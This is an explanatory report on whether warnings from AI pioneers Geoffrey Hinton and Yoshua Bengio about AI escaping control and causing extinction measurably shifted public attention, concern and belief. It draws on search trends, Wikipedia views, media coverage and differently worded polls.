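# Measured effects of AI pioneers' warnings on public concern about AI

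## What did the pioneers warn of, and what would show that they changed minds?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who did much of the founding work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since the spring of 2023, both have warned publicly that AI could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Other researchers and the heads of several AI companies joined them. Meanwhile, pollsters kept asking the public how much they worried about AI and how likely they thought such an outcome was. Researchers can use these polls to study whether the warnings changed people's minds, though a rise in worry after a warning doesn't prove that the warning caused it.

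### Why people might listen

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped build the technology they warn about. *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) credits Hinton with popularising backpropagation, a widely used method of training neural networks, and with a 2012 paper on image recognition that helped start the industry's current interest in AI. *AI's existential risks* (GZERO Media) describes Bengio as the most cited computer scientist in the world in 2022. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. According to *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'* (Mila), the body that gives the award called the three "fathers of the deep-learning revolution".

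Hinton had also given up his job at Google. He wrote on Twitter that he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since he was speaking against his own life's work and his former employer's business. But he perhaps gave up less than the headlines implied, since he was 75 and gave his age as part of the reason for leaving, as Brown noted in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

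The pioneers were not unanimous, however. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed the best-known warning of 2023 on the day it came out, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

### The warnings, by date

A handful of events have dates sharp enough for someone to look for an effect:

- 1 May 2023: the *New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google. Two days later Hinton repeats the warning at a technology conference.
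- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with Hinton and Bengio among the signatories.
- October 2023: Hinton appears on the American television programme *60 Minutes* and says that AI might one day take over from humanity, an interview that CBS News summarised in *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*.
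- 8 October 2024: Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) announced.
- April 2025: Bengio gives a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), recorded on 8 April. A more technical talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), carries the date 22 April.

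Unlike the other events, the Nobel Prize was not a warning. It gave Hinton a title that newspaper readers recognise and gave reporters a reason to ask about the dangers of AI again. A new wave of warnings came in September 2026.

Many polls and experiments refer to the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Existential risk", a wider term that often appears beside extinction risk, also covers a permanent loss of human control. The Center wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, including the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.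 Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

That mixture of names complicates any claim that the pioneers changed minds. Someone who became uneasy after hearing about the statement may have been reacting to three company heads warning about their own product, and may never have noticed the two professors.

### Four things that could have changed

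Attention is what people look up, read or watch. Researchers track it through searches, page views and audience figures. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are. Belief is how likely they think an outcome is, such as human extinction from AI within fifty years. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or choose as important. Gallup (2026) measures it by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Salience is probably the least clearly defined of the four. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, judged the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

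A viewer who sees Hinton on *60 Minutes* might search for his name that evening and never think of it again, in which case only her attention has changed. She might instead raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 5% but worry no more than before because she sees nothing to be done, which is a change in belief but not in concern. Or she might keep her old estimate and worry more because a likeable old man has put the danger into words. In any of these cases, she might not name AI as a top problem when Gallup calls if her rent has just gone up. If her rent then falls, AI may move up her list of problems even though she has neither read nor felt anything new about it.

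Different measures of public opinion also give different results in real data. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI rose dramatically after the release of ChatGPT, with no significant shift in overall sentiment towards AI. In April 2023 YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, but even more were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. That same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about worry, the likelihood of extinction and the most likely existential threat, and the answers to these questions are not interchangeable.

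### What else happened in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before Hinton left Google. Press coverage had already changed by the time he left. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI and stronger negative sentiment after the launch than before it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk. A poll from April 2023 therefore predates the pioneers' most famous warnings, but not all of them. Hinton had also discussed the future of AI on television by then, in an interview that CBS (2023) broadcast on 25 March.

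In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Millions of people were also trying chatbots and may have drawn their own conclusions.

ChatGPT's effect on public worry is harder to separate from that of the warnings than the effect of other news, because ChatGPT may have caused both the warnings and the worry. Bengio has said that ChatGPT led him to change course by showing that AI was moving much faster than expected. If it alarmed the public too, warnings and public worry would rise together even if the public had never heard of Bengio.

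Many Americans were already worried about AI before Hinton's departure. On 3 April 2023, a month before he left, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Some 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 16 May, which Reason reported, found that 61% of 4,415 adults believed AI could threaten the future of civilisation. The two results can't be used to measure a trend, because one poll asked how concerned people were and the other asked whether they thought a threat was possible. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also came two weeks before the CAIS statement, and the Center's press release cited a recent poll with the same 61% figure as a sign of growing public sentiment.

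### What each kind of study can prove

To say that a warning changed minds is to compare the world as it is with a world in which nobody issued the warning. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, put this formally. Each person has a true answer *y*(t) in the world where the event happened and another, *y*(c), in the world where it did not. The effect on that person is *y*(t) − *y*(c). Nobody can observe *y*(c), so researchers substitute the average answer from an earlier poll. On average, the change they then see is

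observed change = true effect + demographic bias + temporal bias + anticipation bias + differential misreporting.

Demographic bias arises when different sorts of people answer the two polls. Temporal bias comes from changes that would have happened anyway, which here include the spread of chatbots and the news from Washington. Anticipation bias arises when the coming event has already affected answers to the first poll. It is probably small for Hinton's resignation, which the public did not foresee, though the March interview and the pause letter had already exposed some people to the message. Differential misreporting arises when people become more or less candid, or careful, between the polls. After a month of alarming headlines, some respondents may say they are worried because that seems the sensible answer.

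The table ranks six designs from weakest to strongest by how well they deal with these errors.

| Design | What it would have to show for the pioneers to get the credit |
|---|---|
| A single poll | That people give the warnings as the reason for their worry, and are right about it |
| Two polls, before and after | A rise over a gap of days, with identical wording and no other AI news in between |
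| A long tracker | A break from the earlier trend when a warning came out, repeated at later warnings |
| A survey in the field when the news broke | A jump at that date among comparable respondents, larger than the jumps at arbitrary dates |
| A panel that re-interviews the same people | A bigger change among people who met the warning than among similar people who missed it |
| A randomised experiment | A bigger change after a pioneer's warning than after the same words from somebody else |

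Before-and-after polls are common, but it is easy to read too much into them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares about 1,500 Swiss respondents from early 2022 with a similar number from July and August 2023, and finds lower acceptance of AI in four of seven decision-making scenarios. The title points to the boom in generative AI, but Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement also came between the two surveys, and the results can't show how much of the change, if any, came from each.

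Steady poll results are just as ambiguous. When YouGov asked 1,989 American adults its extinction question again on 20 November 2023, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. This is evidence against a large and lasting rise in concern on this question, but it does not rule out that the warnings raised concern while growing familiarity with chatbots lowered it.

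A tracking poll helps because its earlier readings show where opinion was already heading. Pew Research Center, for example, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and 52% of the 11,201 adults it surveyed in the summer of 2023 were more concerned. But yearly polls can't separate the effect of an event on May 1 from that of one in mid-March. More frequent polls could, and the later events on the list would then serve as repeat trials. If Hinton's words move opinion, it should also shift in October 2023.

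When a survey happens to be under way during an event, it narrows the before-and-after comparison to days or weeks. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, require that the interview date affect answers only through the event, and that people interviewed before and after it be comparable. Both conditions are hard to meet. If worry is already rising, comparing answers before and after almost any date will show a "significant" increase. People who are hard to reach also tend to answer late, as Muñoz and colleagues found in 18 of 21 countries in the European Social Survey. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports over 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. The standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the nominal 5% rate.

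One suitable survey is AIMS, an American study of attitudes to AI and sentience. Researchers interviewed 1,169 people in April and May 2023 and another 1,099 between May and July, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), so the fieldwork spanned Hinton's exit and the CAIS statement. Anyone comparing answers from before and after those events would still have to show when each person responded and how many of the later respondents had heard the news. Muñoz and colleagues give Nobel Prizes as an example of an event that many people miss.

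Panels remove the demographic problem, since the same people answer twice, but the rest of the world still changes between interviews. Whether a panel should rank above a straddling survey depends on the time between waves. A panel with waves a year apart may well be worse. If the waves are only a week apart, people may repeat their first answer out of habit, which hides part of any effect. Bertoli and colleagues propose giving each person two different surveys in random order, one before the event and one after, so that nobody answers the same questions twice. This works only when researchers know the date in advance, as they would for a scheduled television interview but not for a surprise resignation.

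Only an experiment can separate a warning's effect from that of other events at the time. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a warning or something else, so other influences affect both groups alike. To isolate the source effect, the part of a message's influence that comes from who delivers it, they must keep the wording the same and change only the name. Interviewing participants again weeks later would show whether any change lasted. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants read what researchers give them, whereas most of the public could skip the warnings in May 2023.

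The effect on a whole country therefore depends on how many people a warning reaches as well as how many of them it persuades. If a third of adults came across Hinton's warning and it raised the share of worried people among them by six percentage points, the national share would rise by two points. That rise could easily go undetected in an ordinary poll, since the sampling error for 2,000 respondents is roughly two points.

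## Did people look the subject up after the warnings?

Some people did. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in late May 2023. But searches rose from a very low base, and nobody appears to have published how many people searched or how quickly their interest faded. Wikipedia page views, newspaper archives and broadcast audiences add some detail, but most published figures cover AI in general or a whole television programme rather than the warnings.

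### How Google Trends works

The search figures come from Google Trends, a free tool that charts interest in a search term over time. It gives no counts of searches. As Google explains in its guide to the data, the tool takes a sample of all searches and works out the term's share of them in a given place and period. It then scales the shares so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

reading = 100 × (the term's share at that moment ÷ the highest share on the chart).

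The tool rounds the result to a whole number. In an invented example, a term accounts for 50 of every million searches at its peak and 5 of every million a month later. These figures show how much a reading depends on what else is on the chart.

| | Searches per million | Reading when plotted alone | Reading beside a term that peaks at 5,000 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 50 | 100 | 1 |
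| A month later | 5 | 10 | 0 |

People searched for the term equally often in both cases. On the second chart, any share below 25 per million rounds to 0, so interest could rise tenfold, from 2 per million to 20, and the line would stay at 0. A line near zero may therefore result from the choice of comparison term rather than a lack of interest. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* shows the same rescaling by adding a second topic to a chart.

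West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, warned that rounding can leave an unpopular search term with zeros throughout, and proposed comparing terms in steps to recover differences that a single chart would round away. For example, a researcher could compare the rare term with one about ten times as popular, compare that second term with a third about ten times as popular again, and multiply the ratios.

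Google Trends shows a 0 for any term that very few people search for. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, and on a rare term the noise can look like a spike in interest. A chart of "AI extinction" also leaves out searches for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us". Google recommends charting a "topic" where possible, because a topic includes different spellings, names and languages.

Even a large change in search data may have nothing to do with the news. A forum post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, reports that searches for both terms jumped on 5 June, stayed high for about eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. One suggested cause, an official consultation, did not fit the date of the drop. Public curiosity rarely starts and stops so abruptly, so automated searches are perhaps a more likely explanation. Google acknowledges that, in rare cases, some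 automated searches get into the data.

It is also unclear how well searches track what people know. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI-related terms into a monthly index and compares it with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the comparison covered only three dates. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

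### "AI extinction" and "AI regulation"

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) charts worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025, so the data end a year before the warnings of September 2026. The first of its three charts shows "AI extinction" alone, the second adds "AI suicide", and the third also adds "AI regulation".

On the first chart, searches for "AI extinction" grow unevenly and reach their highest point in four years with the CAIS statement, the best-known warning. The Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety that Britain hosted in November 2023, had little effect. A smaller peak followed in August 2025. In the body of the paper, Trippenbach and colleagues give a bleaker summary, writing that these searches stayed extremely low despite the statement, the summit and the pause letter of March 2023. Both descriptions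 can be true, because searches can reach a record and still be rare, but someone who read only the summary would miss the peak.

They do not say how high that peak was compared with the weeks before it, or how long it took to fade. On a chart of one term, the highest point is always 100, however many people searched. They also do not link any peak to Hinton's departure from Google four weeks earlier. People who heard that news may well have searched for Hinton's name, which is not among the three terms, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of those searches.

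The second chart has much larger peaks, which coincide with news coverage of three suicides linked to chatbots. The coverage was about a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in October 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the August 2025 rise in searches for "AI extinction" was a by-product of the Raine story. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't establish that the story caused the rise.

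Their claim that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the suicide stories of late August 2025 is harder to accept, because they plot that term only beside "AI suicide", whose peak sets the scale. As in the invented example, searches for "AI regulation" could have risen severalfold after the CAIS statement and still rounded to almost nothing. The chart does support the narrower claim in its caption, that interest in regulation after the safety events was small compared with interest in AI suicide in 2025. Plotting "AI regulation" alone would show whether searches for it rose after the warnings.

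Trippenbach and colleagues call search data "illustrative but limited", because searches are volatile, react to media shocks and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. They also argue, partly from their own test of messages, that campaigners should lead with jobs and children instead of extinction. A weak response to extinction warnings helps their case, which is a reason to give their charts more weight than their summary.

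### Why a spike can fade while a belief lasts

People usually stop searching for a subject once they have found what they wanted to know, so a short spike in searches can accompany a lasting change in opinion. Someone who read about the CAIS statement on 30 May might have searched for it, decided that extinction was a real possibility, and had no reason to search again the following week. If a million people did the same, the chart would show a spike lasting only a day or two, even though they had all changed their minds for good.

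The chart would look the same whether a million people searched and became worried, or searched, found an expert who dismisses the danger and thought no more about it. Some of the searches would also come from journalists, students writing essays and people who already agreed with the warning.

People may have heard the warnings even if Google searches stayed flat. Someone who has just watched Hinton explain the danger on television may have no further questions to search for, and others hear about it from a newspaper or a colleague. Since late 2022, people have also been able to ask ChatGPT instead of Google, so searches could fall even while curiosity grows.

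### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes the number of times people open each article, which makes a spike much easier to measure. Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026), for instance, defines an article's ordinary level of attention as the 30th percentile of its daily views, which it exceeds on about 70% of days. The analysis also uses views in the first and last two weeks of the year to gauge how much interest remains after the peak. It distinguishes people like Pope Leo XIV, whose total came largely from one spike, from people like Donald Trump, whom readers look up every day.

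A researcher could use this method to measure how far views of Hinton's Wikipedia article rose above their usual level in May 2023, or after the Nobel Prize in October 2024, and how many days they took to settle. Nobody appears to have published that calculation for Hinton's article, Bengio's or the one on existential risk from AI.

Hinton's Wikipedia article must have had fewer than 928,040 views in the week of his departure. That was the count for the tenth most-read article from 30 April to 6 May, according to The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, and Hinton's article was not in the top ten. This upper limit is loose, since his article could have drawn many times its usual readership and still missed the list.

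ChatGPT's article came third that week with 1,683,770 views, 22% fewer than the week before. The following week it gained about 4%. Hinton's warning did not set off a visible surge in reading about the best-known AI product. ChatGPT's article was the most-read on English Wikipedia in 2023, with 49.5 million views, according to Hypebeast's *"ChatGPT" Is Wikipedia's Most Popular Article of 2023* (2023). In the first half of the year it drew between 100,000 and 400,000 views almost every day. Because people were already reading about AI in large numbers before the warnings, it is hard to pick out any extra interest that the warnings created.

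### News coverage

Counts of news stories measure how many chances people had to come across a warning, but not how many people saw one. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper archive Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search returned more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers.

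Nerlich describes Hinton as a new player in 2023. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk had already given similar warnings in the British press, and English-language coverage had increased from around 2017. The post has no weekly counts, so it can't show how sharply coverage rose after 1 May or 30 May, or when it fell. The search would also miss stories about AI wiping out humanity that didn't use the phrase "existential risk".

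Much of the growth in coverage began with ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examines 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after the launch and finds that media attention to AI rose tenfold. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Together these figures imply roughly twelve times as many articles with language about danger, mainly because newspapers were writing much more about AI overall.

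The second six months run to the end of May 2023, so they include the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and the totals can't separate these from the launch. Language about danger is also an imprecise measure of warnings about AI. The study picks out words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", but only about 48% of the passages it classed as describing a risky situation mentioned AI as part of it.

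More news about AI did not necessarily mean more news about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds that the Swedish press published markedly more articles on AI from January 2023, months before Hinton left Google. Articles about short-term risks increased the most, and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles had no central argument about risk.

### Television and YouTube audiences

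The *60 Minutes* interview with Hinton lasted 13 minutes and aired on 8 October 2023 (CBS, *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*, 2023). An audience figure for that night is hard to find, but those for nearby Sundays give a plausible range. Adweek (2023) reported nearly 11.4 million viewers for the season's first episode in September, helped by an American football game shown just before it, and 7.3 million for the episode a week after the Hinton interview. The previous season averaged close to nine million viewers, and Fortune (2023) put the programme's online audience at a further 15 million views a week across all its stories.

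Many people watch *60 Minutes* every Sunday and would have seen whatever CBS put on, so these audience figures are evidence of exposure to Hinton's warnings but hardly of curiosity about them. Hamas had attacked Israel the day before the broadcast, and a week later the programme devoted most of its hour to the war. October 2023 is therefore a poor repeat trial for the effect of the warnings, because viewers whom Hinton had alarmed had something more immediate to worry about.

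YouTube viewers have at least chosen what to watch. In June 2025 Hinton gave a long interview to The Diary Of A CEO (2025), a popular podcast, which advertised it by citing a 20% chance of human extinction. An undated copy of the video's page shows 9.21 million views. That total built up over time and across many countries, and it may count some people more than once. It doesn't show how many viewers stayed long enough to hear the argument, or how quickly the daily audience shrank.

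Nine million viewers would be about 3.5% of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, too few for even a large change among them to register in an ordinary poll. The interview could have shown up in national polls only if newspapers, online clips and conversation had spread its message well beyond the people who watched it that evening.

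## What do polls about AI and extinction measure?

Polls can detect changes in opinion that don't appear in searches or audience figures, but the results depend heavily on the question. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. That same month, only 4% told Rethink Priorities that AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war. In June, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement. These results are compatible because a person can worry about AI, worry more about nuclear war and want the world to work on both.

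The table compares four kinds of question. YouGov ran the most recent poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), for Yahoo News.

| Kind of question | Wording | Pollster, sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | How concerned people are, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov: 20,810 American adults, 3 April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
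| Agreement | The CAIS statement, word for word | Rethink Priorities: 2,407 American adults, 2–3 June 2023 | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Likelihood | The percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Rethink Priorities: the same 2,407 adults | Median answer 15% |
| Likelihood | How likely it is that the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" comes true "at some point in the future" | Yahoo/YouGov: 1,770 American adults, 23–27 October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |
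| Unprompted | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | Rethink Priorities: 1,452 adults in Great Britain, 31 July–2 August 2024 | 9% name AI |

### Concern

The 46% figure stayed the same when YouGov changed the questions around it. In the first poll, people had just answered a question about a pause in AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed them. After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten said so, and 46% of the whole sample were again concerned.

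Poll respondents may not all mean the same thing by "concerned". Some may answer according to how much the danger troubles them, given how likely they think it is. Others may answer according to how bad it would be if AI ended the human race, in which case almost any answer but "very concerned" sounds odd. People also guess what a pollster wants and think about how their answer makes them look, and few would want to seem unconcerned about human extinction. This ambiguity probably raises reported concern, though it is hard to know by how much.

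On the first reading, a person's concern depends on roughly the product of how likely she thinks extinction is and how bad she thinks it would be. On the second, it depends only on how bad she thinks it would be. If Hinton frightens a viewer by making extinction seem worse, her concern rises even though she thinks it no more likely than before.

The second YouGov poll also asked how likely each cause was to end humanity, and the answers about likelihood and concern sometimes differed widely. 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. This slightly supports using concern as a measure of belief, though similar totals don't show that the same people gave both answers, or that both figures would move together after a warning.

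Naming a particular danger also seems to make people more concerned. Before it mentioned any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. In terms of probability this makes no sense, since extinction from AI is one kind of extinction:

P(extinction from any cause) ≥ P(extinction from AI).

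YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it. So some of the 46% may have had no particular concern about extinction until a pollster suggested a way it could happen.

YouGov has repeated its concern question several times since 2023. A higher figure could mean that people think extinction is more likely, find the idea more frightening, or understand the question differently after months of news about it. A rise in concern is therefore weak evidence that people think extinction is more likely, unless answers to a question about likelihood rise too.

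### Agreement with the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities asked American adults about the CAIS statement three days after the Center published it. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. The sample came from an online panel, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the US population by age, education, party and several other traits.

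The statement is about priorities, so people can agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may feel that a 1% chance of everyone dying deserves plenty of effort. Someone else may put it at 20% and still disagree with the statement, because climate change seems more urgent.

Many of those who disagreed had other problems in mind. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Of these respondents, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme, placing some under more than one.

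| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but said little against the danger itself. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people pointed to other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people.

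Those who thought AI was not yet a threat often judged it by the products they knew. One person could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that this still had not happened 39 years later. The researchers were struck by how many people treated AI's current weakness as reason enough not to worry now, without explaining why it would stay weak or why there would be time to act later.

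Only about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of the 31.2% who rejected the statement) gave disbelief in extinction as a reason for rejecting it. The true share of disbelievers is surely higher, because people wrote down whatever came to mind first and some disbelievers may have agreed with the statement. But the 26% who disagreed in June is clearly not the share of people who think AI could never kill everyone.

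The answers of the 59% who agreed are just as hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse their comments, but noted that many simply repeated that AI was a risk. Some of these people may have been thinking of scams or lost jobs.

### Likelihood

A question about likelihood comes closest to measuring belief, but the form of the answer still matters. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% of people answered zero. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean, so a journalist could accurately report Americans' estimate as 1%, using the most common answer, or as 26%, using the mean.

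In its April survey, Rethink Priorities had offered a scale of words instead, and 66% chose "not at all likely". These answers seem to show far less concern than the median estimate of 15%, but part of the difference may be because the April questions covered shorter periods, the next 10 and 50 years.

Asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answers even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times smaller. An institute employee commented under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that they thought the size of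 the effect had surprised the whole team.

The examples may well have pulled the second set of answers down. Asking people to type a percentage may also push answers up, because few people think to type 0.00001%. Most people probably have no number in mind until they are asked for one, and a rise in the median from, say, 2% to 4% would then be very small compared with the difference that the question's format can make.

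Respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov poll rated the likelihood of five predictions about AI in words rather than numbers. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all. The question had no deadline, so someone who expects this in ten years counts the same as someone who expects it in a thousand. "Destroy" could also mean something short of killing everyone.

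The published results for these predictions have no "not sure" column either. Earlier in the same poll, 13% were not sure whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, so a fair number of people with no view on humanity's destruction may have had to choose an answer. If they split evenly, they would have added several points to the 53%.

People also called nearly everything on the list likely. Some 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both likely, though the two predictions are hard to reconcile. To many people, "somewhat likely" may mean little more than "I can imagine it", in which case the 53% includes many who do not expect the outcome they called likely.

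### Answers without a list

All these questions mentioned the idea of AI destroying humanity before people answered. In its British survey, Rethink Priorities instead gave people three blank spaces to fill in with their own causes of extinction. Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). 9% named AI, about the same as natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had earlier asked a similar question and found that 7% named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

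When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, about 17% chose AI, about twice the share in the Rethink Priorities survey. The list probably accounts for much of the difference, though the surveys were also a year apart. Most people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen only two causes, while nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey named three. The extra answer should have raised the share for AI in the Rethink Priorities survey, as it probably did for climate change, which 38% chose from YouGov's list.

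Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and worry less about that when the pollster has already listed it. Warnings from famous scientists could matter in either case, by bringing the idea to mind or making it respectable.

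For that reason, a question that doesn't mention AI is perhaps the best test of whether a warning has had a lasting effect. But it can miss some concern, because respondents can name only three dangers. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone will leave it out if three other dangers seem worse.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

The salience of AI is even lower. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems.

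They describe these answers as unprompted, but that is doubtful. The foundation repeated the exercise in Sweden in March 2026 with the think tank Futurion. For Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026, "AI is expected to make almost everything worse"), 2,013 people rated how big a problem each item on a list was today. Futurion compares the Swedish results with those from the five countries, which suggests that the earlier survey also used a list. If so, people saw AI on the list and judged other problems to be bigger, rather than simply forgetting about it.

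Asking about problems today is a poor way to find people who fear extinction later, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2045 could honestly call it a small problem in 2025. People may also count their worries about AI as worries about something else. A woman who expects AI to take her job may well rate unemployment, not AI, as the big problem. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the five-country survey, reports that 57% are concerned about AI causing mass unemployment and 60% about it replacing human relationships. The ranking probably understates how much people worry about AI in general, though there is less reason to think it hides much worry about extinction.

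AI seems to rank higher as a public concern in a newer survey. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. Salience may really have risen since June 2025, but Public First asked about the next five years instead of today, and in many more countries.

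AI's absence from a poll's results doesn't show low concern if the poll never asked about AI. Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries asked about 16 categories, and AI was not one of them. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) nevertheless cites AI's absence from that survey as a sign that people who call extinction likely don't worry about it much.

### Comparing like with like

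Two YouGov polls about AI and extinction don't reliably show a trend because they asked about the risk in different contexts. In April 2023, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, in a poll that also asked about eight other causes, including nuclear weapons and alien invasion. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, in a set of five predictions that were all about AI. Some of the nine-point difference may come from a real change in opinion, but these two figures can't show how much.

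Small changes in wording sometimes make little difference to the answers. In its second April poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it cited the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. But nobody can tell in advance which changes will affect the answers, as the large effect of switching from percentages to odds shows.

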